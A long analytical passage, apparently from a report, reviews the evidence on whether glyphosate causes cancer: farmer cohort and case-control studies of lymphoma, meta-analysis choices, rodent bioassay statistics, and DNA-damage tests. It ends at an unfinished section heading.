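By 2013, AHS researchers had drafted an analysis of lymphoma and pesticides that included glyphosate and had longer follow-up. *Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma Risk and Insecticide, Fungicide and Fumigant Use*, published by Alavanja, Hofmann and colleagues in October 2014, left out the herbicides, including glyphosate. One co-author, Aaron Blair, had also worked on the first AHS report, and he chaired IARC's glyphosate meeting less than five months after the 2014 paper was published.

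Kate Kelland of Reuters reported in June 2017 that Blair had known of the unpublished findings during the IARC meeting. Blair had testified in a lawsuit against Monsanto that they showed no link with glyphosate and would have lowered IARC's estimate of the risk. He told Reuters that there had been too much material for one paper and denied holding back the herbicide results to keep them from IARC. The agency replied that its working groups do not consider unpublished findings, and there are good reasons not to let a chairman bring in a draft that no journal has reviewed. But the rule had a serious drawback in this instance, because the working group had to rely on 92 cases when the same cohort had already produced many more.

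Andreotti, Koutros and colleagues published the glyphosate results in November 2017, in *Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study*. They followed 54,251 applicators to 2012 in North Carolina and 2013 in Iowa, and now had 575 cases of NHL, 440 of them in glyphosate users. They ranked users by lifetime days of spraying, weighted for how they mixed and applied the chemical and what protection they wore. The top quarter had a relative risk of NHL of 0.87 (0.64–1.20) compared with people who had never used glyphosate.

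One weakness is that 37% of the applicators skipped the second questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their later use from their enrolment answers and other characteristics. Errors in those estimates would tend to hide an effect. But the result barely changed when the researchers used only people who answered both times (0.90) or only the answers given at enrolment (0.82). The missing questionnaires did not affect the cancer counts, which came from the state registries.

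How much might these data have changed IARC's view? The usual way to pool studies is to take the logarithm of each estimate, weight it by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, average the results and convert back. The standard error can be recovered from the interval:

SE = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

Pooling the six studies in the table this way, with 1.6 for the Midwest, gives 1.27 (1.01–1.59). If 0.87 from the update replaces 1.1 for the AHS, the pooled estimate falls to 1.11 (0.91–1.36). The substitution is rough because Andreotti and colleagues compared the heaviest users with non-users and gave no figure for users as a whole. The working group could still have called the evidence limited based on the case-control studies alone, but its meta-analysis would no longer have supported that conclusion.

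The update also found a possible link between glyphosate and acute myeloid leukaemia. Applicators in the top quarter of exposure had 2.44 times the rate of the disease (0.94–6.32), and a later analysis that ignored the last 20 years of exposure gave 2.04 (1.05–3.97) for the top third. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the Science Media Centre that such a result would easily arise by chance when researchers look at 22 types of cancer.

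A possible link between glyphosate and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, had already weakened when data from the same cohort were reanalyzed. In the first report, glyphosate users had 2.6 times the risk (0.7–9.4), but that analysis included 22 cases because it left out everyone with incomplete answers. *Multiple Myeloma and Glyphosate Use* (Sorahan, 2015) included those people and found 1.24 times the risk (0.52–2.94). Andreotti and colleagues, with 88 cases among users, found 0.87 times the risk for the heaviest users.

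### The 41% figure and the choice of exposure group

In February 2019 Zhang, Rana and colleagues reported in *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* that high exposure raised the risk of NHL by 41%, with a pooled estimate of 1.41 (1.13–1.75). Three of the five authors, Luoping Zhang, Emanuela Taioli and Lianne Sheppard, had sat on the EPA's advisory panel. The team combined the AHS update with the five case-control studies, using the most heavily exposed group from each study that reported one. They reasoned that if glyphosate causes lymphoma, the effect should be easiest to see in people with the most exposure and enough time for a tumour to develop.

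This approach is sensible, but it leaves choices open. Zhang and colleagues used an AHS result with a 20-year lag, which ignores any exposure in the 20 years before each point of follow-up as too recent to matter. Kabat objected that this was the highest of the update's five results for the heaviest users, and the only one above 1. The results were 0.87 with no lag, and 0.87, 0.83, 0.94 and 1.12 with lags of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years.

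The table shows how the pooled estimate changes with the group taken from the Canadian study and the 2008 Swedish study (rows) and the lag used in the AHS (columns). The inputs from the other three studies stay the same.

| | AHS lagged 20 years (1.12) | AHS lagged 10 years (0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users in Canada and Sweden | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) | 1.18 (0.95–1.46) |
| All users in Canada and Sweden | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 1.09 (0.89–1.32) |

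The top left cell reproduces the published result. Each choice alone removes roughly 40% or more of the excess risk, and together they remove most of it. The lag has a large effect because the AHS has 54% of the weight in that cell. That weight depends on the pooling method. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and weights them more evenly, gives 1.51 (0.95–2.40) for the top right cell. The point estimate stays high because the AHS loses most of its influence, but the interval includes 1.

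Zhang and colleagues had made long lags part of their hypothesis, so Kabat overstated his criticism when he claimed there was no particular justification for the 20-year lag. The lagged data are a bigger problem for that hypothesis. When Andreotti and colleagues ranked users only by days of spraying, with a 20-year lag, the relative risks from the lightest quarter to the heaviest were 1.52, 0.95, 0.97 and 1.13. Only the lightest users had a significantly higher risk than non-users, which is hard to explain if glyphosate is the cause.

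### Larger pools and the latest evidence

Other researchers went back to the records of individual participants, which lets them define exposure the same way across studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Glyphosate-Based Herbicide Exposure*, by Gagnier and O'Connor (2026), summarizes the two largest case-control pools. The North American pool (Pahwa and colleagues, 2019) had 1,690 patients and 5,131 controls, including those from the Midwestern and Canadian studies. Glyphosate users had an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11–1.83), which fell to 1.13 (0.84–1.51) after adjustment for other pesticides. For people who handled glyphosate on more than two days a year, the adjusted odds ratio was still 1.73 (1.02–2.94). This is probably the best remaining evidence for an effect, but recall bias could also explain it, and the trend with total lifetime days of use disappeared after the same adjustment.

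The InterLymph consortium's 2022 pooled analysis covered 9,229 patients and 9,626 controls from ten studies in North America, Europe and Australia. Eight of the studies had data on glyphosate. Excluding multiple myeloma, Gagnier and O'Connor calculate an odds ratio of 1.13 (0.97–1.33) for any glyphosate use.

*Pesticide use and risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoid malignancies in agricultural cohorts* (Leon et al., 2019) combined the AHS with cohorts from France and Norway, for a total of 316,270 people. Leon had also worked on IARC's 2014 meta-analysis. This time the estimate for NHL as a whole was 0.95 (0.77–1.18). The researchers had to infer the French and Norwegian farmers' exposure from the crops they grew, which is a cruder measure than asking them.

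The same team did find a higher risk of one subtype, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, at 1.36 (1.00–1.85). In the Norwegian cohort, adjusting for other exposures raised the estimate for that subtype from 1.26 to 1.67, whereas the EPA expected adjustment to lower it. The case-control studies point to a different subtype. *Occupational exposure to glyphosate and risk of lymphoma* (Meloni and colleagues, 2021) found an odds ratio of 3.7 (1.06–12.8) for follicular lymphoma in Italy, where only 2.2% of subjects had ever been exposed. InterLymph's figure for the same subtype was 1.48 (0.98–2.25) with a ten-year lag, but the three cohorts gave 0.79 (0.52–1.21). Chance is a plausible explanation for all of these results, because the studies tested so many subtypes and the two designs agree so little. *Exposure to pesticides and risk of Hodgkin lymphoma in an international consortium* (2023) covered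 the same cohorts and found no increase in Hodgkin lymphoma, a separate disease, with glyphosate, but it had only 91 cases.

Gagnier and O'Connor published a meta-analysis in July 2026 and concluded, with "high confidence", that glyphosate herbicides are associated with NHL. Their first random-effects estimates were 1.11 (0.98–1.27) for any use and 1.18 (0.97–1.44) for the highest exposure. They then dropped two papers that reported hazard ratios instead of odds ratios, and the estimates rose to 1.23 (1.00–1.53) and 1.47 (1.04–2.06).

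One of the two papers did not belong there because it concerned how long Californian lymphoma patients survived, which has no bearing on who gets the disease. The other was the pooled analysis of three cohorts. By dropping it, they lost the data on French and Norwegian farmers but still had the AHS data from the 2017 update.

They also preferred less adjusted figures, such as 1.43 over 1.13 from the North American pool, arguing that the fuller models had too many variables for the number of cases. They warn that false positives become more common when there are fewer than ten exposed cases per variable. But that pool had 113 glyphosate users among its patients and, by their count, eight variables in the fuller model, or about 14 users per variable. Using 1.13 would have lowered their estimate for any use.

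Gagnier and O'Connor found no new eligible study since 2022, so recent disagreements are about how to combine old data. In 2016, the EPA's advisers had suggested that new data might come from people who manufacture, formulate and handle glyphosate products in bulk. At least 15 companies had registered such products, and these workers may receive larger doses than farmers do, without farmers' exposure to cattle, diesel fumes and other pesticides. The advisers knew of no published study of these workers.

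## Tumours in mice and rats

Rodent studies avoid the main weaknesses of the studies of farmers because the laboratory sets each animal's dose and examines every animal after death. Even so, the three bodies disagreed more sharply about the animals than about the farmers. IARC's working group concluded that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, while EPA staff attributed none of the tumours they evaluated to glyphosate. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, compared several such disputes and concluded that the one over glyphosate arose more from disagreement about the animal evidence than from the difference between hazard and risk. Their co-author Christopher Portier, a statistician, was the invited specialist at IARC's meeting and later published the fullest statistical case for IARC's interpretation of the animal studies.

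### How a two-year bioassay works

A standard study uses about 400 young animals, divided into three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with 50 males and 50 females. The laboratory assigns them to groups at random and, in nearly all the glyphosate studies, mixes the chemical into their feed. Rats eat it for about two years and mice for 18 months or two years. Staff then kill the survivors, and a pathologist uses a microscope to examine thin slices of dozens of tissues from them and from the animals that died earlier.

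Pathologists count benign adenomas separately from malignant carcinomas. Statisticians often also test the two combined if they arise from the same kind of cell, because an adenoma can develop into a carcinoma.

The trend test checks for a rise in tumours with dose across all the groups, while a pairwise test compares one dosed group with the controls. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the chemical had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

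### Five kidney tumours

The longest argument is about the male mice in Knezevich and Hogan's 1983 study. In the final count, five of the 198 had kidney tumours.

| Daily dose (mg/kg) | 0 | 157 | 814 | 4,841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice examined | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Mice with a kidney tumour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The Cochran-Armitage test, the standard trend test, starts by adding up the doses of the mice that have tumours. Here the total is 0 + 814 + (3 × 4,841) = 15,337. The average dose across all 198 mice is 1,467, so the doses of five mice picked at random would be expected to add up to about 7,334. The observed total is 8,003 higher.

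Whether that excess is surprising depends on how much the total varies by chance. Its standard deviation is:

SD = √[ p(1 − p) × Σ n(d − D)² ]

In this formula, p is the share of all the mice that have a tumour (5/198), n is the number of mice in a group, d is the group's dose and D is the average dose. The sum over the four groups is about 780 million, which makes the standard deviation 4,382. The excess is 8,003 / 4,382 = 1.83 standard deviations. On a normal curve, a value at least that high occurs by chance 3.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.034.

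However, a normal curve is a poor approximation when there are only five tumours. The exact method instead counts all the ways to choose five mice out of 198, about 2,410 million. In about 156 million of these, the five mice's doses add up to 15,337 or more. This happens when four or five of the tumours are in the top group, or when three are there and at least one is in the 814 group. Dividing 156 million by 2,410 million gives a p-value of 0.065. EPA staff obtained the same figure, as did Portier (2020) in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*.

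The pairwise test compares the top-dose group, where three of 50 mice had tumours, with the controls, where one of 49 did. If four tumours were distributed at random among those 99 mice, at least three would occur in the top-dose group 32% of the time.

The same five tumours give p-values of 0.034, 0.065 and 0.32. IARC's working group called the trend significant, which fits the normal approximation, while EPA staff reported that neither test was significant. The exact method is better for so few tumours, but the difference between 0.034 and 0.065 is small and should not determine whether a chemical is judged to cause cancer. The tumour is also rare in this strain. The EPA's records of 14 earlier control groups at the same laboratory show three kidney adenomas in 815 mice.

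The pathologist who first read the slides did not report the single tumour in the control group. In 1985 the manufacturer had a consultant re-examine the original kidney sections, and the consultant found a small adenoma in one control mouse. The next year the EPA asked for three more sections from each kidney of every male mouse, including the controls. A group of pathologists then read all the sections without knowing which mice had received glyphosate. Their final count included the control tumour, and they classified three of the other four as carcinomas. They unanimously concluded that glyphosate had not caused the tumours, because neither statistical test gave a significant result, no mouse had more than one kidney tumour and the kidneys showed no related damage. They also noted that little was known about the usual rate of these tumours in this stock of mice.

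One mouse makes a large difference to the result:

| Control mice with a tumour | Trend, normal approximation | Trend, exact | Top dose against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first reading) | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
| One (final reading) | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.316 |

The manufacturer commissioned the search that found the tumour, which is a reason for suspicion. But the later sections came from all the groups, and the final readers did not know the doses, so the final count is more reliable than the first. Even in that count, the highest-dose group had three tumours, where fewer than one was expected based on the laboratory's earlier controls.

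The EPA placed glyphosate in Group C, for possible human carcinogens, in 1985 because of these kidney tumours. A year later, an advisory panel preferred Group D, "not classifiable", reasoning that only adenomas had increased and that the increase was not significant. The first reason does not match the final reading, which included three carcinomas. The panel also advised the agency to demand further studies in rats, mice or both, and the two that followed were in rats. In 1991, a committee chose Group E, for evidence of non-carcinogenicity, citing a lack of evidence in both species and little concern about mutations. The new rat studies could support that conclusion for rats, but they could not explain the kidney tumours in mice.

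### The missing pairwise results

EFSA's experts and EPA staff gave similar reasons for discounting the tumours in this and other studies, and both put the lack of significant pairwise results first. The table shows seven of the findings EPA staff examined, with uncorrected p-values. Haemangiomas are benign tumours of the blood vessels, and haemangiosarcomas are malignant ones.

| Tumour and study | Affected animals, from controls to top dose | Trend | Top dose against control |
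|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, male mice (Knezevich and Hogan) | 1/49, 0/49, 1/50, 3/50 | 0.065 | 0.316 |
| Haemangiosarcoma, male mice (Atkinson) | 0/47, 0/46, 0/50, 4/45 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| Malignant lymphoma, male mice (Wood) | 0/44, 1/46, 2/48, 5/45 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Haemangioma, female mice (Sugimoto) | 0/48, 0/47, 2/45, 5/45 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Testis, rats (Lankas) | 0/47, 3/49, 1/47, 6/50 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
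| Liver adenoma, male rats (Brammer) | 0/44, 2/48, 0/48, 5/49 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Mammary gland, female rats (Wood) | 2/48, 3/51, 1/50, 8/50 | 0.007 | 0.053 |

The objection is also inaccurate for some of these. Four of the seven pairwise results are significant before correction, and those for haemangioma and testicular tumours remain significant after the EPA's correction for multiple comparisons.

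It also conflicts with the EPA's 2005 guidelines, under which significance "in either kind of test is sufficient" to reject chance as the explanation. EPA staff quote that passage but add that the guidelines are not a checklist and that they judged each significant result in light of all the other evidence. That approach is reasonable, but it does not make the lack of a significant pairwise result evidence against a trend.

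Pairwise tests miss many real effects in groups of this size. If none of 49 control mice has a tumour, five of 50 dosed mice must have one for the difference to be significant. In Atkinson's study, the four haemangiosarcomas just miss significance against the 47 controls. The trend test also includes the 96 mice at the two lower doses, none of which had the tumour, and gives a p-value of 0.003. Portier points out that requiring both tests to be significant makes reviewers more likely to overlook a real effect.

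EPA staff also gave less weight to a trend if the tumour rate did not rise with each increase in dose. With so few tumours, one or two animals can determine whether it does. If two more rats at the middle dose had developed mammary tumours, the rate of those tumours would have risen at every step.

Accepting a significant result from either test, however, makes false positives more likely. IARC's working group counted an increase in benign pancreatic tumours in male rats. In Stout and Ruecker's study, these affected 1 of 43 controls and then 8 of 45, 5 of 49 and 7 of 48 rats as the dose rose. The low-dose group differs significantly from the controls (p = 0.018), but there is no significant trend (p = 0.176). Because the tumours were most common at the lowest dose, they are weak evidence of an effect of glyphosate.

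The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) has since agreed with IARC on the general point. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for a new review of the animal studies, does not require a tumour to pass both tests or to increase steadily with dose.

### Earlier control groups

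Regulators also compared tumour rates with those in historical controls, the untreated animals of earlier studies. This comparison is most useful for rare tumours, or when the tumour rate in a study's own control group seems unusual. In Wood's mouse study, malignant lymphoma occurred in none of the control mice and 11% of the top-dose mice. In ten earlier studies at the same laboratory, the rate in untreated mice ranged from 0% to 32% and averaged 8.7%. EPA staff observed that the rate in every group in Wood's study was within that range.

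A range like this is a lenient standard because the most extreme earlier study sets its upper limit. Fourteen of the 45 top-dose mice could have had lymphoma without exceeding it. The EPA warns in its own paper against dismissing a significant increase only because it falls inside the historical range. The historical average is more informative, and it gives the regulators a better argument, because the top-dose rate of 11% is close to the average of 8.7% and the control group had unusually few lymphomas. But the two lower-dose groups were also well below the average. If this batch of mice had a low natural rate, the study's own controls are the right comparison, and the top-dose group stands out against them.

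A reviewer's conclusion can also depend on which historical figures they choose. Lankas found testicular tumours in 12% of rats at the top dose. That is above the historical range for all animals (3.4% to 6.7%) but within the range for those that survived to the end of the study (6.2% to 27.3%). EPA staff noted that the rate of kidney adenomas in mice was within the historical range, which had an upper limit of 3.3%. Adding the carcinomas brings the rate at the top dose to 6%.

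Portier used a test that includes the historical data in the calculation instead of looking only at their range, and got a p-value of 0.008 for the kidney tumour trend in the 1983 study. That result is reliable only if the historical animals closely match those in the study. IARC participants objected in 2016 that just one of the mouse studies used the same strain as the historical data in the German assessment, and that this study appeared more than a decade after those data. Lunn and colleagues want historical controls from the same laboratory and supplier, within two or three years of the study.

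### Very high doses

An animal study should not exceed the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose it can use before general toxicity confuses the result. For instance, severely poisoned tissue may develop tumours as it repairs itself, which would have little relevance to people who receive far less. EFSA's experts discounted tumours that increased only at or above the MTD or the "limit dose" of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram per day. EPA staff gave less weight to tumours that appeared only near or above the limit dose.

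The limit dose is mainly a practical rule, so that laboratories need not feed animals ever larger amounts of a fairly harmless substance, whereas the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) depends on how the dose affects the animals. Portier notes that neither agency found a top dose above the MTD in any study it reviewed. EPA staff acknowledged that glyphosate's low toxicity makes an MTD hard to define. They also could not establish whether very high doses overwhelm the body's normal handling of the chemical, because the available experiments had tested too few doses.

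General toxicity could explain the kidney tumours and haemangiomas at the top dose in the two mouse studies where that dose was above 4,000. Tarazona and colleagues list signs of toxicity in both. Knezevich and Hogan's mice lost weight and had changes in the liver and bladder, and Sugimoto's had loose stools, swollen intestines and ulcers. These effects began at the middle dose, around 800. General toxicity does not explain the haemangiosarcomas in Atkinson's study or the lymphomas in Wood's. The top doses there were about 1,000 and 810, and the EU reviewers themselves found that neither caused a relevant toxic effect.

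In 2016 the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, the international panel whose reports IARC had used, concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that it does in mice at very high doses. For mice, this describes the evidence better than saying either that glyphosate does not cause cancer or that it has been shown to do so.

### Tumours that did not recur

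If glyphosate causes a particular tumour, similar studies at similar doses should usually find it again. EPA staff made this a central argument, and it is convincing for the testicular tumours. Lankas gave his rats no more than about 31 milligrams per kilogram. Three later studies of the same strain used doses at least 30 times as high and found no such increase.

The argument is much weaker for the mice. EPA staff wrote that kidney tumours, haemangiosarcomas and malignant lymphomas each occurred only in the one mouse study where they had evaluated that tumour. This cannot be literally true, because Portier gives trend p-values for lymphoma in male mice from both Atkinson's study (0.087) and Sugimoto's (0.016), and there must have been lymphomas to count in each. Tarazona and colleagues also acknowledge that each of the three tumours had a significant trend in two mouse studies. EPA staff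 seem to have run statistics only on tumours that the original report or a reviewer had flagged, and then treated the rest as absent.

The EPA counted two of its six mouse studies as free of suspicious tumours, but both are poor evidence. In one, by Reyna and Gordon, pathologists examined only ten mice per sex at each dose, and no dose exceeded 50 milligrams per kilogram. Lunn and colleagues exclude this study because the EPA had noted a suspicion that the laboratory that ran it falsified data. The other study tested a different salt of glyphosate at 56% purity.

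To check consistency formally, Portier pooled studies of the same sex and strain with this model:

ln[ P / (1 − P) ] = a + b × dose

P is the probability that an animal has the tumour. Each study has its own starting level, a, so a laboratory with naturally high tumour rates does not distort the result. All the studies share one slope, b, and the test is whether b is above zero. A separate test checks whether the studies' slopes are similar.

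Pooling five studies of male CD-1 mice gives a p-value below 0.001 for kidney tumours, and the dose-response slopes do not differ significantly between studies. Four of the studies have individual p-values of 0.065, 0.981, 0.062 and 0.005, and there were no kidney tumours in the other. The 0.005 comes from a 1999 study by Takahashi that only the joint FAO/WHO panel described. Mice given 7,470 milligrams per kilogram in that study died early, and excluding them raises the pooled p-value to 0.011.

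The other mouse tumours are less consistent. Atkinson found four haemangiosarcomas at about 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, but the 1983 study found none at nearly five times that dose. Lymphomas in male mice increased in the 18-month studies (pooled p = 0.005) but not in the two-year ones (p = 0.686). In Portier's own test, the dose-response slopes for both tumours differed between studies. The sexes also differ, with kidney tumours increasing in males and haemangiomas in females. Portier replies that many known human carcinogens cause a given tumour in only one sex or strain.

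Portier also found a recurring tumour in rats that the EPA did not evaluate in its paper. Keratoacanthomas, benign skin growths, had significant trends in male rats in three of four studies of the Sprague-Dawley strain (p = 0.042, 0.047 and 0.029). The exception was Lankas's low-dose study. The pooled p-value is below 0.001. The EU reviewers had reported no significant trends in the three rat studies that they considered but IARC did not. Portier found at least one in each, and the EPA's own table includes one of these trends, for mammary tumours. The rat evidence is less reassuring than the EU account suggests, although most of these tumours are benign and each of the three keratoacanthoma results is only just significant.

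Regulators also expected to see precursor lesions, early changes such as an overgrowth of cells where a tumour later forms, but they found few or none. In the 1983 mice, one kind of change in the kidney tubules affected 15 controls but only 7 mice at the top dose. Long-lasting inflammation of both kidneys rose from 5 mice to 11, but EPA staff do not regard it as a step towards this tumour. Portier counts the inflammation as supporting evidence, along with signs of tubule damage in other studies, including Takahashi's.

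The EPA has the stronger argument about that inflammation. In general, though, the absence of precursors weakens a tumour finding without ruling it out, because a pathologist examines only a few thin slices of each organ and can miss them. EPA staff also wrote that the kidney tumours showed no progression to malignancy, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of one carcinoma at the middle dose and two at the highest.

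### Chance across 500 tests

These findings come from about 500 trend tests, covering dozens of tissues in both sexes across a dozen or so usable studies. If glyphosate had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 would still be significant.

The true number of expected false positives is lower, because rare tumours seldom produce them. Suppose that three mice out of 200, in four equal groups, have a certain tumour. The trend is significant only if all three are in the top group, which happens by chance 1.5% of the time. If only two mice have the tumour, the trend can never be significant. The expected number of false positives therefore has to be calculated from the actual data.

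The EPA's correction doesn't account for the hundreds of other tumours that the pathologists could have found. Its adjusted p-values match those produced by treating the trend test and the three pairwise tests for a single tumour as one set of four, which makes it harder for each result to reach statistical significance.

Two analyses published in 2020 did address it, and they reached opposite conclusions. Portier's covers 13 studies. In the other, *Accounting for multiple comparisons in statistical analysis of the extensive bioassay data on glyphosate*, Crump, Crouch, Zelterman and colleagues extracted individual animal records from ten studies. Syngenta Japan's *グリホサートカリウム塩 要旨及び評価結果*, a manufacturer's literature summary on a glyphosate salt, describes their method in detail.

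Crump and colleagues used a computer to reassign the animals at random to the dose groups within each study and sex, keeping each animal's tumours together and the number of survivors in each group unchanged. They then repeated every trend test on the shuffled data. Doing this many times shows how often chance alone would produce results as striking as the real ones. The method also handles the half of the studies in which pathologists had examined every tissue in the control and top-dose animals but not in all the others.

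| | Portier | Crump and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 13 | 10 |
| Trend tests | 496 | 525 |
| Significant increases (p ≤ 0.05) | 41 | 24 |
| Probability of so many by chance | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| The same for stronger results (p ≤ 0.01) | below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Significant decreases (p ≤ 0.05) | not reported | 26 |

The most significant result in the ten studies was for haemangiosarcomas in the Atkinson study, with a p-value of 0.0013. In 26% of the shuffles, at least one tumour type had a p-value that low or lower. Crump and colleagues also ran a reduced analysis of 304 tests, which avoided counting an adenoma both on its own and in a combined category. The probabilities changed little, to 0.17 for the most significant result and 0.12 for the number of significant results.

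They also found that more types of tumour became significantly rarer with dose than became more common, and the strongest decreases were too numerous to put down to chance (p = 0.002). Few people would conclude that glyphosate prevents cancer. Lower body weight may partly explain the decreases, because lighter rodents tend to develop fewer tumours of some kinds and the top-dose animals weighed less in several studies. If so, it could also have hidden some increases.

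Some of the gap between the two analyses comes from Portier's use of historical controls. Eight of his 41 significant results depend on them. In male CD-1 mice, where he finds the strongest evidence, they account for five of the 11 significant results and five of the eight strongest. He applied the historical data to those five after the ordinary test had narrowly missed significance, with p-values between 0.062 and 0.065. Retesting near misses with historical data makes false positives more likely.

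Crump and colleagues' method is also limited, because it counts significant results across all the studies without giving extra weight when the same tumour recurs in the same strain, which is the pattern a real effect would produce. Portier's pooled tests do measure that recurrence, but their results should be discounted somewhat because he reports them only for tumours that were already significant in at least one study.

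Crump and colleagues describe their result as "no strong evidence" that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, which is about right. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.08 are not strong evidence of harm, but they are far from ruling it out. IARC's finding of sufficient evidence rested mainly on two mouse studies, with five kidney tumours in one and four haemangiosarcomas in the other, plus benign tumours in rats. That is a weak basis for calling a causal link established. The studies that IARC did not weigh have since made the kidney tumours more credible as evidence.

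Lunn and colleagues decided not to correct for multiple comparisons. They argue that reviewers already weigh each tumour's biological plausibility, and that the US National Toxicology Program has found few false positives in its own studies. This is defensible for a single study by an experienced laboratory, but less so for a body of evidence with 500 tests, in which reviewers know beforehand which tumours they are looking for.

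### The Ramazzini study

The newest large experiment used much lower doses. The Ramazzini Institute, a research centre in Bologna, gave Sprague-Dawley rats either glyphosate or one of two commercial herbicides, Roundup Bioflow (sold in Europe) or RangerPro (sold in the US). Exposure began on the sixth day of their mothers' pregnancy and continued through drinking water until the rats were two years old. *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (Panzacchi et al., 2025) reports the cancer results.

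The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram per day. The lowest equals the EU's acceptable daily intake for consumers. The highest is the level at which EU regulators expect no harmful effect, and is about a hundredth of what the most heavily dosed mice received in 1983.

The researchers found significant trends or increases in benign and malignant tumours with all three substances. The sites included the blood (leukaemia), skin, liver, thyroid, nervous system, ovary, mammary gland, kidney, bladder and bone. Most of the increases were in tumours that normally affect fewer than 1% of these rats. In the treated groups, 40% of leukaemia deaths happened before the rats were a year old. The researchers concluded that their results strongly support IARC's finding of sufficient evidence in animals.

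If these results hold up, they are more worrying than anything in the older studies, because the objection about extreme doses no longer applies. The early deaths are also hard to attribute to the ordinary tumours of old age. But the results do not fit the earlier evidence well. The significant trends Portier found in seven older rat studies do not include leukaemia, though several of those studies used more than 20 times the Ramazzini top dose. Exposure before birth might explain the difference, since the older studies did not include it. A second laboratory could test this by repeating the experiment, again starting exposure before birth.

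Multiple testing is also a severe problem in this study, which had 18 treated groups (three substances, three doses and two sexes), each examined for tumours at many sites. The researchers compared their animals with historical as well as concurrent controls, so the questions about matching that critics put to the regulators also apply to their results.

Lunn and colleagues raise some practical concerns about low-dose studies in general. Groups of 50 animals may be too small to detect an effect. Ordinary rodent feed contains traces of glyphosate, so the controls are probably not completely unexposed. Glyphosate can also stick to glass, so the true dose in drinking water is uncertain. These problems would tend to hide an effect or obscure the dose, so they do not explain why the institute found so many tumours.

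The existing EU and US verdicts predate the study, though the EU agencies have its original data tables, according to Lunn and colleagues. The NIEHS began its own review partly to take the results into account. Its team had planned to judge whether the animal evidence as a whole is sufficient, but is now preparing journal articles that will assess the studies without making that judgement.

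## Tests for DNA damage and other mechanisms

Tumour counts in rodents seldom show how a tumour began, so laboratories study that in shorter experiments on bacteria, cells and animals. By early 2015 they had run more than 200 such tests on glyphosate and products containing it. From these tests, IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic, while the EU reviewers thought it unlikely to be. EPA staff saw no convincing evidence that it causes mutations in animals that swallow it.

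### What the tests detect

The bacterial mutation test uses bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need, spread on plates that lack it. Only bacteria in which a new mutation restores the missing ability can multiply, so if more colonies grow on plates treated with a chemical than on untreated ones, the chemical causes mutations. Some runs include liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless chemical into a harmful one. A positive result is a serious warning, since mutations are permanent and cancers develop through them. But the test misses chemicals that break or misplace whole chromosomes.

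The micronucleus test detects chromosome damage. When a cell divides, a broken piece of chromosome, or an entire chromosome, may be left out of both new nuclei and form a tiny nucleus of its own, called a micronucleus. Laboratories usually count micronuclei in young red blood cells from the bone marrow of mice, where they are easy to see because these cells have already expelled their main nucleus. Many cancers have this kind of chromosome damage, but a damaged cell may also die.

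In the comet test, technicians embed single cells in a gel, dissolve their membranes and apply an electric current. Broken DNA drifts out of the nucleus and forms a tail like a comet's. The method is quick and sensitive, but the cell may repair the breaks, die of them or turn them into a mutation, and the tail does not show which will happen. A positive comet test is therefore weaker evidence about cancer than a positive test for mutations or chromosome damage. EPA staff gave more weight to mutations and chromosome damage than to strand breaks, and they gave the most weight to tests in live mammals.

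### Key characteristics and modes of action

IARC's working group organised this evidence around ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, a method so new that the agency's *Preamble* did not mention it. Scientists had drawn up the list by looking for properties that the agents in Group 1 share. As Tarazona and colleagues summarize it, a carcinogen may:

- react directly with molecules such as DNA (act as an electrophile)
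- be genotoxic
- disturb DNA repair
- change how genes are switched on and off
- cause oxidative stress
- cause chronic inflammation
- suppress the immune system
- act through receptors, such as those for hormones
- make cells immortal
- alter how cells grow, die or obtain nutrients

The working group found strong evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic and induces oxidative stress, and weak evidence that it affects receptors, cell growth or death, and the immune system. It noted that glyphosate is not an electrophile. IARC regarded the strong evidence as independent support for the Group 2A classification.

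Regulators ask instead for a mode of action, a plausible series of events that leads from the chemical to the tumour. For example, a chemical might kill cells in the bladder, so that the survivors divide rapidly to replace them and some of the new cells become cancerous. Reviewers then check whether each event happens at the right time and dose, and whether it could happen in people. Apart from genotoxicity, regulators mostly use such evidence to lower a classification, for instance when a tumour arises in a way that has no human equivalent. IARC has more often used mechanistic evidence to raise a classification, doing so for 52 agents and lowering it for eight. The EU reviewers never worked out a mode of action for glyphosate because they had already decided that it did not cause the rodent tumours.

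The list of key characteristics is based on known carcinogens, so it does not show how many harmless chemicals have the same properties. If most chemicals cause oxidative stress at a high enough dose, finding it is only weak evidence that a chemical causes cancer. The regulators' approach is more demanding, but it gives reviewers no reason to look at mechanisms once they have dismissed the tumour findings, even if a mechanism might have made those findings more credible.

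### Benbrook's count

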